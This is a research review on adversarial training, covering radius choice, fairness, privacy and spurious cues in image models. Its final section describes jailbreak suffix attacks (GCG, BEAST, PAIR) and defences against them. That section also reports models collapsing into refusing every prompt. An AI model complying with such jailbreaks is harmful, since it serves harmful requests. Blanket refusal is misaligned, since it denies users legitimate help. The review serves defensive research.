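Adversarial training can also help when the training and test data come from different conditions. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks to identify bird species from spectrograms, which show how strong each frequency is over time. Most of the training data are high-quality recordings of a single bird, while the test recordings come from fixed outdoor microphones and include wind, traffic and several birds singing at once.

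They chose the radius on recordings from one site. The score is mean average precision across species, where 1 is perfect. The radii are L∞ limits on standardized spectrograms, so they aren't comparable with the limits for images.

| Network | Ordinary | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| AudioProtoPNet | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

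Adversarial training beat ordinary training at every radius, by up to 0.10. But most of the gain was already present at a radius of 0.001, a two-hundredth of the largest. The method also perturbs the network's weights during training, as AWP does, and these weight perturbations may account for much of the improvement.

At seven other sites, training at 0.1 raised the average score from 0.38 to 0.41 for ConvNeXt and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet. ConvNeXt's top prediction was correct in 57% of clips, up from 56%, but at one site this share fell from 61% to 53%.

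The networks also gained little robustness. When networks trained at 0.1 faced an attack on the classification loss at 0.05, they lost almost all of their performance. They were trained on one-step attacks but tested on ten-step attacks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adversarial perturbations can work as data augmentation, but it doesn't show that a model can resist large perturbations without losing some of its ordinary performance.

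### Relying on the background

Cows usually stand on grass, so a classifier can learn to identify cows by the grass. Researchers call such a cue spurious because it often appears with the class but doesn't define it. Moayeri and colleagues showed that adversarial training can make a linear model rely more on spurious cues, depending on the norm used to measure the perturbation.

To see why, suppose a core feature predicts the target and a spurious feature always has the same value. A model can put a weight of 1 on the core feature or split it into 0.5 on each. An L2 attack of size ε shifts the prediction by ε times the L2 length of the weights, which is 1 in the first case and 0.71 in the second, so splitting helps. An L∞ attack shifts it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases, so splitting doesn't help.

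That changes if the spurious feature varies on a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a model can make the same predictions by putting a weight of one third on that feature alone, and an L∞ attack then has only a third of the effect. Training against L∞ attacks therefore favours a spurious feature when it is harder to disturb than the core feature.

Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, using ResNet18 and ResNet50, both norms, and five radii for each norm. One test measured how much accuracy fell when objects were pasted onto random backgrounds instead of backgrounds from the same class. Accuracy fell more than it did for an undefended network in nine of the ten L2-trained networks, but in only five of the ten L∞-trained ones. For a ResNet50 trained at an L2 radius of 5, it fell by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% for the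 undefended ResNet50.

In a second test, the networks learned to tell water birds from land birds using images in which 95% of the birds had a matching background, and then had to classify birds on the wrong background. All ten L2-trained networks lost more accuracy than the undefended ones, as did six of the ten L∞-trained networks. In both tests, the drop grew almost steadily with the training radius.

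The evidence on L∞ training is mixed. In some cases it seemed to reduce reliance on the background, which the theory doesn't explain. The lower clean accuracy of these networks may be part of the reason, since they have less accuracy to lose.

On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and surroundings, the adversarially trained networks lost a larger fraction of their accuracy than undefended networks. They showed no extra loss under noise and blur, which leave the link between object and background intact. This supports the idea that spurious cues cause the extra loss on ObjectNet, although ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects.

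Spurious cues can make a network more robust. Moayeri and colleagues trained ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 images tinted so that the colour partly revealed the class. The more reliable the tint, the better the networks withstood attacks on test images with the same tint. Adversarial training may therefore favour such cues because they help against the attacks it uses.

### Unequal accuracy between classes

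Average error can hide large differences between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 raised clean error much more for cats and dogs than for cars and ships. Clean error for cars was only 6.1% after training.

Ma, Wang and Liu (2022), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Fairness*, measured how the differences in accuracy between classes change with the training radius. They trained ResNet50 at four radii and attacked it with FGSM at 16/255. The last column is the standard deviation across the ten classes, calculated from the variances they report. Accuracies are in percent.

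| Training radius | Cat | Deer | Horse | Ship | Average | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 12.0 | 17.5 | 39.9 | 34.2 | 28.9 | 11 |
| 8/255 | 10.9 | 16.7 | 49.6 | 53.5 | 37.7 | 15 |
| 12/255 | 8.9 | 13.7 | 50.4 | 60.4 | 39.4 | 18 |
| 16/255 | 7.8 | 13.7 | 51.4 | 62.4 | 41.3 | 20 |

Robust accuracy rises by 12 points on average, but it rises by 28 points for ships and falls by about four points each for cats and deer. Someone who cares about the hardest classes would choose a smaller radius than someone who looks only at the average.

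Ma and colleagues also found that, under stronger attacks, the spread in accuracy between classes grows with the training radius, but part of that growth is due to low average accuracy at small training radii. Under PGD at 16/255, the ResNet50 trained at 4/255 averages only 3% accuracy, so its classes can't differ much. Training at 16/255 raises the average to 24% and the spread from about 3 to 12 points, so the spread shrinks relative to the average. The falling accuracy on cats and deer under FGSM is better evidence of harm, because low averages can't explain it.

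They also proved that the spread increases with the training radius for a linear model with two bell-shaped classes, under certain conditions on their widths. When the widths are equal, the decision boundary lies slightly closer to one class than to the other. The training attack narrows the gap between the classes, and the boundary's offset is inversely proportional to the remaining gap, so a larger radius pushes the boundary further into the weaker class. In the earlier example with two points, the gap closed completely and the model stopped predicting the rarer class.

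### Leaks about the training data

Someone with access to a model can sometimes tell whether a particular record was in its training set, which would be a serious leak if the records were medical files. These membership inference attacks exploit differences in how a model behaves on training examples and on new ones. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested six robust training methods, and all six made models more vulnerable to such attacks than ordinary training did.

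One likely reason is that robustness carries over poorly from training images to new ones. If a model resists perturbations of an image much better than usual, it was probably trained on that image. The 2019 paper links the size of the privacy leak to this difference in robustness, to the model's capacity and to the perturbation radius used in training, but that doesn't establish that the leak grows steadily with the radius.

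## Can the range of useful radii be widened?

Raising the radius gradually can make training succeed where it would otherwise fail, but it doesn't change the training objective, the data or the model. Researchers have tried changing each of these. Some changes allow training at a larger radius with less loss of clean accuracy. Others help a model trained at one radius withstand larger perturbations or other kinds of attack.

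### Adding weight decay

In 2018, Galloway and colleagues proposed weight decay as a sounder method than adversarial training, though they accepted that the two can complement each other when perturbations are small. Later studies have mostly examined the two together. At commonly used strengths, weight decay alone doesn't make a deep network robust. Ordinary training usually includes it, and the resulting networks still misclassify nearly every CIFAR-10 image under an attack of 8/255.

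Within adversarial training, though, the strength of weight decay matters a lot. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) found three different strengths among 21 published methods and trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 at each strength. The training and test radii were both 8/255, and accuracies are in percent.

| Weight decay | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
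|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.9 | 49.5 | 46.4 |
| 0.0002 | 86.1 | 52.1 | 48.7 |
| 0.0005 | 86.1 | 56.6 | 52.2 |

Clean accuracy hardly changes, but accuracy under AutoAttack rises by almost six points. Many new training methods gain less than that, so a comparison between methods can mislead if they use different weight decay. With TRADES, raising weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 added about three points.

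Weight decay helps because it limits robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy peaks and then declines on test images while it keeps rising on training images. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports that robust overfitting is worse at larger training radii and fairly mild at 2/255. Weight decay should therefore matter more as the radius grows, but Pang and colleagues tested only 8/255. Their networks with weaker weight decay learned faster and overfitted sooner. The table shows each network at its best point in training, so stopping early didn't remove the difference between them.

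Too much weight decay also does harm. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani (2022), in *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay*, searched a range of fixed strengths and found that low values led to overfitting and high values kept the network from fitting the training data. Even the best value, 0.00089, left some overfitting. They therefore recalculated the strength at every training step:

$$\lambda_t = c\,\frac{\|\nabla L\|}{\|w\|}$$

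Here ∇L is the gradient of the adversarial loss, *w* is the weights and *c* is a constant. The formula keeps the pull towards smaller weights proportional to the size of the loss gradient, so the penalty fades when the gradient does, much like the penalty that Goodfellow and colleagues saw in adversarial training of linear models. Galloway and colleagues had argued that weight decay doesn't need to fade if its strength is carefully tuned.

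Ghiasi and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, replacing the best fixed weight decay with adaptive weight decay raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.2% to 50.0% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%. But Pang and colleagues reached 52.2% under AutoAttack with a fixed weight decay, using a slightly deeper network and a different training schedule. The baseline of Ghiasi and colleagues may therefore have been weak for reasons other than its fixed weight decay.

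Weight decay doesn't prevent catastrophic overfitting either. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* reports that a network trained on one-step attacks with an L2 penalty on its weights still lost its robustness late in training. There is strong evidence that weight decay helps many-step training at 8/255, but these experiments don't show whether it makes larger radii usable.

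### A separate radius for each image

Galloway and colleagues also wrote that a mathematically correct version of adversarial training would give each example its own radius, based on the example's distance from its class average, and would shrink the radii during training. They thought this required too many settings and preferred weight decay. Later researchers adopted the idea of separate radii, but the successful schedules increase the radius during training.

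*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) uses the same radius for every image for a few epochs, then adjusts each image's radius once per epoch. It attacks each image at slightly more than its current radius and increases the radius if the network still classifies the image correctly. Otherwise, it attacks at the current radius, keeps that radius if the network classifies the image correctly, and reduces it if not. If the network misclassifies an image even without an attack, it trains on that image unperturbed.

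On CIFAR-10, this raised a ResNet18's clean accuracy from 83.2% to 87.3%, while its accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack of radius 8/255 fell from 42.4% to 41.2%. Balaji and colleagues also trained networks at every fixed radius from 1/255 to 8/255, and their method achieved a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than any of those networks.

The ImageNet results show a limit. The table compares the accuracies, in percent, of a ResNet-50 trained at a fixed radius of 16/255 and one trained at separate radii. The attacks targeted a random wrong class, which makes them easier to withstand.

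| Test radius | Fixed radius | Separate radii |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 51.0 | 62.7 |
| 4/255 | 50.9 | 61.5 |
| 8/255 | 49.1 | 54.6 |
| 12/255 | 44.7 | 39.9 |
| 16/255 | 35.8 | 22.7 |

Separate radii help up to 8/255 and hurt from 12/255. A smaller fixed radius might produce much the same pattern, but the ImageNet experiment did not include one.

Another limitation of the rule is that it lowers an image's radius whenever the attack succeeds, even if the image is clear and the network has simply learned it badly. Balaji and colleagues did find that many images with small radii looked ambiguous, and that perturbations of 16/255 visibly changed their class.

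A more recent method sets the radius by formula instead of trial and error. Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, use

$$\varepsilon_i = \frac{8}{255}\, e^{\alpha m_i}$$

where *m* is the probability the network gives to the correct class minus the highest probability it gives to any other class. It ranges from −1 for a confident mistake to 1 for a confident correct answer. With α = 0.58, the radius can be anywhere from about 4.5/255 to 14.3/255. Training uses 4/255 for the first 80 of 110 epochs and applies the formula after that.

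For a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 51.9% to 54.2%, and clean accuracy rose from 86.2% to 86.8%. Accuracy under twenty-step PGD rose by about 2.5 points at 6/255 and 10/255 and by 3.5 points at 12/255, so the gain holds across a range of perturbation sizes.

In a test with α = 0.1, every radius is within about 10% of 8/255, yet clean accuracy is 88.9%, well above the baseline, and accuracy under AutoAttack is 51.7%. The higher clean accuracy therefore probably comes from the initial phase at 4/255. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.58 adds 2.5 points under AutoAttack and lowers clean accuracy by about two points.

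Fakorede and colleagues also tried a version whose radii never fall below 8/255, and it did almost as well, at 54.1%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using larger radii for easy images rather than smaller radii for hard ones. They did not test a larger radius for all images with the same initial phase, so part of the gain may come from the higher average radius. Radii can be too large even for easy images. At α = 1.2, which allows radii up to about 27/255, clean accuracy fell to 83.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 53.5%.

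### Training that allows for changed labels

Addepalli and colleagues designed Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training for radii at which some perturbations change what an image shows and others don't. "Oracle" is their word for the answer a person would give. Asking people about every training image would be impractical, so the method constructs perturbations of each kind and treats them differently. It builds on AWP, the version of TRADES that also perturbs the weights. With a maximum radius of 16/255, training proceeds as follows:

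1. The radius stays at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then rises in a straight line to 16/255 in the last epoch.
2. Until the radius reaches 12/255, training uses the ordinary TRADES penalty.
3. From then on, training alternates between perturbations meant to preserve the class and perturbations that may change it.

To make class-preserving perturbations, the attack raises the loss while keeping the perturbed image perceptually close to the original, as measured by LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to two images. Addepalli and colleagues found that the network usually used for LPIPS couldn't tell the two kinds of perturbation apart but that an adversarially trained one could, so they compute LPIPS with a running average of the weights of the network being trained. That network is trained to give these perturbed images the same output as the clean originals.

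For the other kind, the attack first makes a reference image by perturbing the clean image at a radius of at least 16/255. Perturbations this large, when computed on a robust network, tend to make an image look like another class. The method then trims the perturbation to the current radius and trains the network on the result, using a mix of the network's outputs on the clean and reference images as the target.

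Suppose the network classifies a clean picture as 90% frog and 10% deer, and the reference image as 30% frog and 70% deer. If the clean output has a weight of 0.8 in the mixture, the target is 78% frog and 22% deer. The network may therefore become somewhat less sure of "frog" as the image becomes more like a deer.

The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of the method and AWP on CIFAR-10. The gradient-free test combines two attacks, Square Attack and RayS. Addepalli and colleagues prefer this test at 16/255 because the attacked images mostly still look like their original class to a person.

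| Network | Method | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Gradient-free, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | AWP | 80.5 | 49.9 | 27.2 | 19.2 |
| ResNet18 | Oracle-aligned | 80.2 | 50.9 | 29.6 | 22.1 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | AWP | 85.4 | 56.2 | 30.9 | 23.1 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Oracle-aligned | 85.3 | 58.0 | 35.3 | 26.6 |

The new method does better at both sizes with almost no loss of clean accuracy, and takes about the same time to train. The wide network also withstands several unseen kinds of attack better than the AWP network does. Its accuracy is 34.5% against L2 attacks of size 1, compared with 28.9% for the AWP network, and 45.7% against L1 attacks of size 5, compared with 37.3%.

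But it isn't the most robust method at 16/255. With a ResNet18, plain PGD training at that radius is four points more accurate under GAMA and about a point more accurate under Square Attack. However, PGD training has low clean accuracy, so its overall accuracy is higher only if attackers alter more than about 80% of the images at this radius.

When Addepalli and colleagues removed both the LPIPS term and the mixed target, accuracy at 16/255 surprisingly rose, from 22.7% to 24.9% under GAMA and from 31.2% to 32.0% under Square Attack. Clean accuracy fell from 80.2% to 77.2%, and accuracy at 8/255 fell by about one point. These two components, which allow for changed labels, therefore protect accuracy on clean and mildly perturbed images. The gain over AWP at 16/255 must come from the rest of the training method, such as the rising radius and stronger weight perturbations.

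This could still be the right trade, because under the usual test a network also scores higher if it still answers "frog" after a perturbation has turned the frog into a deer. Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast images change class at smaller perturbation sizes than high-contrast ones, and that their method's advantage over AWP was larger on high-contrast images. They intended that pattern, but contrast is only a rough substitute for asking people what the images show.

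### Teaching the network to be unsure

Stutz and colleagues change the target more drastically. Their method, confidence-calibrated adversarial training, trains the network to be less confident the further an image moves from the original, so that the system can reject suspicious inputs instead of classifying them.

The training attack looks for the allowed perturbation that makes the network most confident in a wrong class. The target for the resulting image is a mixture of the correct label and a uniform distribution, which gives every class the same probability. The weight of the correct label is

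$$\lambda(\delta) = \left(1 - \min\!\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}$$

with ρ = 10. The label fades quickly. At a tenth of the training radius, its weight is about 0.35, so with ten classes the target probability for the correct class is 41%. At half the radius, the weight is about 0.001 and the target is practically uniform. Half of every batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels, which gives the network a reason to stay confident on those.

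Extending low confidence to unfamiliar inputs makes more sense than extending the high confidence that standard adversarial training demands. Stutz and colleagues hoped a network would extend low confidence to larger perturbations and other norms.

They tested this in 2020 on SVHN, training every robust network on L∞ perturbations of up to 0.03. As in their other tests, every network could reject low-confidence inputs. The table gives error rates in percent; the clean errors were measured before rejection.

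| Attack | Undefended | Standard, half clean images | Standard, all adversarial | Confidence-calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| L∞ 0.03 | 99.9 | 56.0 | 48.3 | 39.1 |
| L∞ 0.06 | 100.0 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 53.1 |
| L2 2 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.5 | 29.0 |
| L1 24 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 31.7 |
| L0 10 | 83.7 | 73.6 | 89.4 | 3.5 |

The calibrated network does better in every row, and far better against attacks in the unseen norms. The network trained only on adversarial examples does slightly worse than the undefended one against L0 attacks.

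However, the L2 figure must understate the true error. An SVHN image has 3,072 values, so an L∞ perturbation of 0.03 has an L2 size of at most 1.66. An L2 attacker with a limit of 2 can therefore use every perturbation that the L∞ attacker can, and more. The true L2 error should be at least about 39.1%, the error under the L∞ attacks, even allowing for small differences in which images the system rejects. The L2 attacks evidently missed many perturbations that cause errors. CIFAR-10 shows the same inconsistency: the calibrated network's error is 68.4% for L∞ attacks of 0.03 but only 52.2% for L2 attacks of 2.

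Other results suggest that the network is hard to attack with the usual methods. On SVHN, the best single attack run produced an error of 23.6%, while all 84 runs combined produced 39.1%. The gap was smaller for the standard network trained with half clean images, at 52.1% and 56.0%. When different runs fool a network on different images, more runs or better attacks would probably fool it on more. The error figures for unseen attacks are therefore best treated as lower limits.

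On CIFAR-10, the calibrated network failed to extend robustness to larger L∞ perturbations. At 0.06, twice the training radius, its error was 92.4%, about the same as the two standard networks' 93.7% and 90.3%. It also had a higher error than both at the training radius, although its clean error was much lower, at 10.1% compared with 16.6% and 19.4%. On MNIST, by contrast, the calibrated network's error was only 11.9% at 0.4, where both standard networks failed completely.

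Rejection also changes what counts as a successful attack. An attacker who makes the system reject a road sign has not caused a wrong answer, but the car must still act without having classified the sign. This kind of robustness is therefore more useful where a person can check the rejected inputs than where the system must act at once.

### Training on several norms

A network trained on several norms usually resists attacks in each norm less well than a network trained on that norm alone. Generalist, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, is designed to reduce this loss. It trains a separate copy of the network for each norm, with its own training settings, and keeps a running average of the copies' weights. After epoch 75 of 120, the copies periodically restart from that average so that they don't drift too far apart. The finished model is the average, so it is no larger than an ordinary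 network.

Here are the results for WideResNet-32-10 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, in percent. MSD is an earlier method that combines several norms in a single training attack.

| Training | Clean | L∞ 8/255 | L2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 87.3 | 46.1 | 54.0 |
| MSD | 86.3 | 46.7 | 67.1 |
| Generalist, L∞ and L2 | 88.1 | 53.3 | 68.1 |
| Generalist, L∞, L2 and clean images | 89.7 | 50.6 | 63.4 |

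The two-copy version of Generalist beats the L∞-only network even against L∞ attacks, but that network is a weak baseline, so the result is weaker evidence that a network can cover a second norm without losing L∞ robustness. Fakorede and colleagues report 51.9% accuracy against L∞ attacks and 58.5% against L2 attacks for a similar network with ordinary L∞ training. Generalist's advantage over that network is only about 1.4 points for L∞ but still almost ten points for L2.

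Better training on a single norm can give much of the same benefit. The wide network that Addepalli and colleagues trained only on L∞ perturbations has 58.0% accuracy against the same L∞ attack and 64.1% against the same L2 attack. This is almost five points higher than Generalist on L∞ and four points lower on L2.

Adding a third copy trained on clean images raises clean accuracy by 1.6 points but lowers accuracy against both attacks, so averaging the weights doesn't remove the conflict between the tasks. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the gains over ordinary L∞ training are also small, about one point for L∞ and 1.7 for L2.

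Wang and colleagues report a "union" score of 60.7% for the version with two copies, which is the average of its robust accuracies under the two norms. The share of images on which the network withstands both attacks can be at most 53.3%, the lower of the two accuracies. They tested these networks at the perturbation sizes used in training, so the results show robustness to more norms but not to a wider range of sizes.

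### More data, larger models and a human limit

Scaling up training gives the network more to learn from without changing the objective. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 depends on model size, the amount of training data and the quality of the generated images. They then used formulas fitted to these results to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more data.

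The formulas showed that earlier record-holding networks had used computing power inefficiently. A better-balanced network beat the previous best with 20% less computation in training and 70% less in use. The most robust new network reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three percentage points above the earlier record. But the formulas predicted that robust accuracy would rise slowly and level off at around 90%, however much computing power is used in training.

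To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best network. From the answers, they estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because about a tenth of the test images no longer match their original labels after a strong attack of 8/255. The study was small, and the images came from attacks on one very robust network. Such attacks are especially likely to make an image resemble another class, so attacks on a weaker network might change the class less often.

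Progress since then has been slow. The top score in Bunzel's July 2026 survey is only slightly higher, at 75.28%. If people can manage about 90%, the best networks are still about 15 percentage points behind. These scores are all for a radius of 8/255, and no one has yet shown whether networks this large can train at 16/255 without the heavy loss of clean accuracy seen in small ones.

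## Do language models show the same limits?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a change to the request that makes the model comply anyway. Adversarial training keeps its min-max form, in which an attack alters harmful requests and the model learns to refuse the altered versions. Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer.

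Tests on harmful requests can't detect when a language model has collapsed into refusing everything, because such a model has an attack success rate of zero. The equivalent failure in an image classifier, giving the same answer to every input, shows up as low robust accuracy. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of R2D2, an earlier method, had to add training on ordinary conversations to stop their model from refusing every prompt.

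### Three measures of size

Text has no equivalent of the pixel scale. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while rewriting every word can preserve it. Researchers have used three measures:

- The number of tokens the attacker adds, usually as a suffix after the request.
- The distance moved in the model's internal vectors. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the attacker may move each embedding by up to ε. This is the closest match to an image radius, but most of the points an attacker can reach correspond to no actual text.
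- The computation spent on the attack.

Computation measures the attacker's effort, which is closer to attack strength than to perturbation size. In the image experiments, more attack steps found more damaging perturbations within the same radius. We also cannot convert one measure into another, because a 20-token suffix has no fixed radius and a complete rewrite of the request has no suffix length.

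### Short attacks in training, long attacks in testing

Searching for long suffixes during training takes a lot of compute. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argued that a model can learn to resist a suffix of length *M* by training only on suffixes of a length proportional to √*M*.

Their theorem concerns a much simpler system, a one-layer linear transformer that solves regression problems. Each prompt contains *N* worked examples, each pairing an input *x* of *d* numbers with the answer *w·x*. The hidden weights *w* change from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer the pattern from the examples to predict the answer for a new input. The attacker appends *M* further examples and moves each of their inputs by an L2 distance of up to ε, leaving their answers unchanged. *M* represents suffix length.

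Fu and colleagues replaced the worst-case loss with a formula that is never smaller, solved the training problem exactly for that formula, and bounded the trained model's error under attack. If the suffixes are not much longer than the original prompt and ε grows like √*d*, the bound is

$$O(d) + O\!\left(\frac{d^2}{N}\right) + O\!\left(N^2\,\frac{M_{\text{test}}^2}{M_{\text{train}}^4}\right)$$

Only the last term, *N*²(√*M*_test / *M*_train)⁴, depends on the two lengths. If the attack becomes four times as long, doubling the training length keeps this term the same.

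For a concrete case, take 100 worked examples, inputs of ten independent numbers with variance 1, and ε = √10. The paper also gives a more exact bound, before the simplification, and its values are:

| Perturbed examples in training | Perturbed examples in testing | √test / train | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 0.5 | 47 |
| 20 | 100 | 0.5 | 55 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.0 | 160 |

The relation holds fairly well here. But the last term of the simplified bound is 625 in both of the first two rows, even before we multiply it by an unspecified constant, so a fixed ratio stops the term from growing but doesn't make it small.

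A bigger problem is that the exact bound can't show that the trained model beats one that ignores the prompt and always answers zero. That model would have an error of 5 in this example, whatever the attacker did, and the bound can never fall below four times that error.

In the same example, the formula for the trained weights gives predictions on clean prompts that average 90% of the right value after ordinary training, 52% after training with 10 perturbed examples and 26% after training with 20. Stronger attacks in training shrink the predictions, much as a large radius shrinks the weights in linear regression. The bound keeps improving as the predictions shrink because it doesn't include the added error on clean prompts, so the theorem doesn't show whether the training length can be too large.

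### Suffixes of up to 120 tokens

Fu and colleagues also trained five chatbots, each with 7 or 8 billion weights, on adversarial suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens, and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. The training attack, GCG, uses gradients to choose the tokens. An attack on a request counted as successful if any of ten sampled answers was harmful.

Against GCG, the success rate correlated with √*M*_test / *M*_train in all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. This supports the general idea but is weak evidence for the square root, since any ratio that rises with the attack length and falls with the training length could also correlate. Against other suffix attacks, the correlation was sometimes weak or absent. For Llama-3-8B, it was 0.26 against one attack and zero against another. In some of these cases, training had reduced the success rate almost to zero, so there was little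 variation to correlate with the ratio.

The clearest figures come from a larger model, Vicuna-13B. These are GCG's success rates on 100 harmful requests, in percent:

| Training suffix | 5 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 80 tokens | 120 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 92 | 99 | 96 | 96 | 98 |
| 5 tokens | 11 | 30 | 53 | 67 | 68 |
| 20 tokens | 12 | 11 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

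With training on 5-token attacks, the benefit shrinks from 81 points to 30 as the attack gets longer, just as the gain in the image results shrinks beyond the training radius. With training on 20-token attacks, the benefit doesn't shrink even when the attack is six times the training length, and no CIFAR-10 model kept its full benefit that far beyond its training radius.

The attack may be part of the explanation, because GCG ran for 500 steps at every length even though longer suffixes have many more combinations to search. An attacker with 120 tokens should be able to do about as well as one with 5, so a drop in success rate from 12% to 7% reflects chance or an incomplete search.

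Did longer training suffixes ever do harm? Fu and colleagues published detailed results for two models trained at 20 and at 30 tokens, attacked with GCG and with BEAST, a suffix attack not used in training. Averaging their success rates over short suffixes (5 to 20 tokens) and long ones (80 to 120 tokens) gives:

| Model and attack | Short, trained at 20 | Short, trained at 30 | Long, trained at 20 | Long, trained at 30 |
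|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, GCG | 8.7 | 10.7 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B, BEAST | 10.0 | 14.7 | 9.0 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, GCG | 6.3 | 7.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, BEAST | 8.7 | 15.3 | 18.3 | 11.7 |

In all four rows, the model trained on longer suffixes does worse against short ones. In three rows it does better against long ones, though the difference is negligible for Llama-3-8B under GCG. This pattern resembles the CIFAR-10 sweep, in which training at a large radius reduced accuracy against small attacks, but most of the differences here are only a few points on 100 requests. The cause may also differ, because an image radius of 12/255 includes all smaller perturbations, whereas these models were trained only on suffixes of exactly 30 tokens. Kurakin and colleagues' image models, trained at one fixed size, had a similar weakness, and drawing the suffix length at random during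 training might remove it here.

### Training on continuous changes

Searching for tokens is slow because the attacker must choose among separate options. Xhonneux and colleagues instead attacked the embeddings with ten gradient steps, much like PGD on an image, and reported needing at least 299 times less computation than R2D2. Their method, CAT, trains the model to make a fixed refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely when the request is perturbed. It also trains on ordinary conversations. A variant, CAPO, replaces those conversations with a loss that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

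In these 2024 experiments, robustness to continuous changes often carried over to real text. CAT reduced GCG's success rate from 70% to 5% on the small model Gemma-2B, and from 87.5% to 17.5% on Mistral-7B. It worked less well against PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request. PAIR's success rate on Mistral-7B fell only from 90% to 77.5%. Each figure is based on only 40 requests.

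Training with a single attack step also worked, lowering GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points. One-step training on images collapses at larger radii, but Xhonneux and colleagues tested it at only one radius, so we don't know whether language models have a similar threshold. When they removed the limit on the perturbation, the attack broke every model, as one would expect.

One experiment, with Gemma and CAPO, did vary the radius, but the paper's main text and appendix report opposite results. According to the main text, larger radii brought more robustness and less general ability. According to the appendix, as the radius rose from 0.0125 to 0.1, GCG's loss fell from about 14.9 to nearly zero, which means the model became easier to attack. Over the same range, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 0 to about 39%, the level of the original model.

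The main text's account is more plausible, since a larger radius trains the model against more perturbations, but only the appendix gives figures. In both accounts, one model resists the attack but has no general ability left. Its MMLU score of zero is worse than guessing, so it had evidently stopped giving usable answers. This model is the closest example in this literature to a constant classifier, but it is unclear from the paper whether a large or a small radius produced it.

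*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) extends the regression theorem to embeddings. Its bound on the error improves as the training radius grows. But for a given embedding matrix, predictions in its solution also shrink towards zero at large radii, so the bound doesn't show that a larger radius is better. The experiments used a single radius, 0.05. The table shows, in percent, how CAT affected GCG's success rate and the share of ordinary answers that a judge model preferred to an older chatbot's.

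| Model | GCG success | Preferred answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 7.4 | 91.0 → 15.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 → 12.6 | 76.9 → 36.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 → 3.4 | 86.0 → 45.7 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 → 18.0 | 64.0 → 41.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 → 23.6 | 86.7 → 67.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 20.6 | 91.1 → 77.1 |

The same radius lowers Qwen's score by 14 points and Mistral's by 75. A radius that suits one language model may be far too large for another, perhaps because their embeddings differ in scale. Fu and Wang's own method adds a penalty that evens out how strongly the embedding matrix stretches different directions. It raised Vicuna's score to 65.1%, with a GCG success rate of 16.4%, but lowered Llama-3.1's score to 29.7%.

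An attack can also perturb activations deeper in the network. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) trained models against such attacks, hoping to trigger failures for which developers have no example inputs. For a classifier of texts about injuries, this gave a slightly better balance between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on human-written attacks than training against embedding perturbations. They used several perturbation sizes but pooled the results, so the effect of each size isn't visible. They did not test jailbreaks, and they write that the perturbation size is hard to interpret or choose in a principled way.

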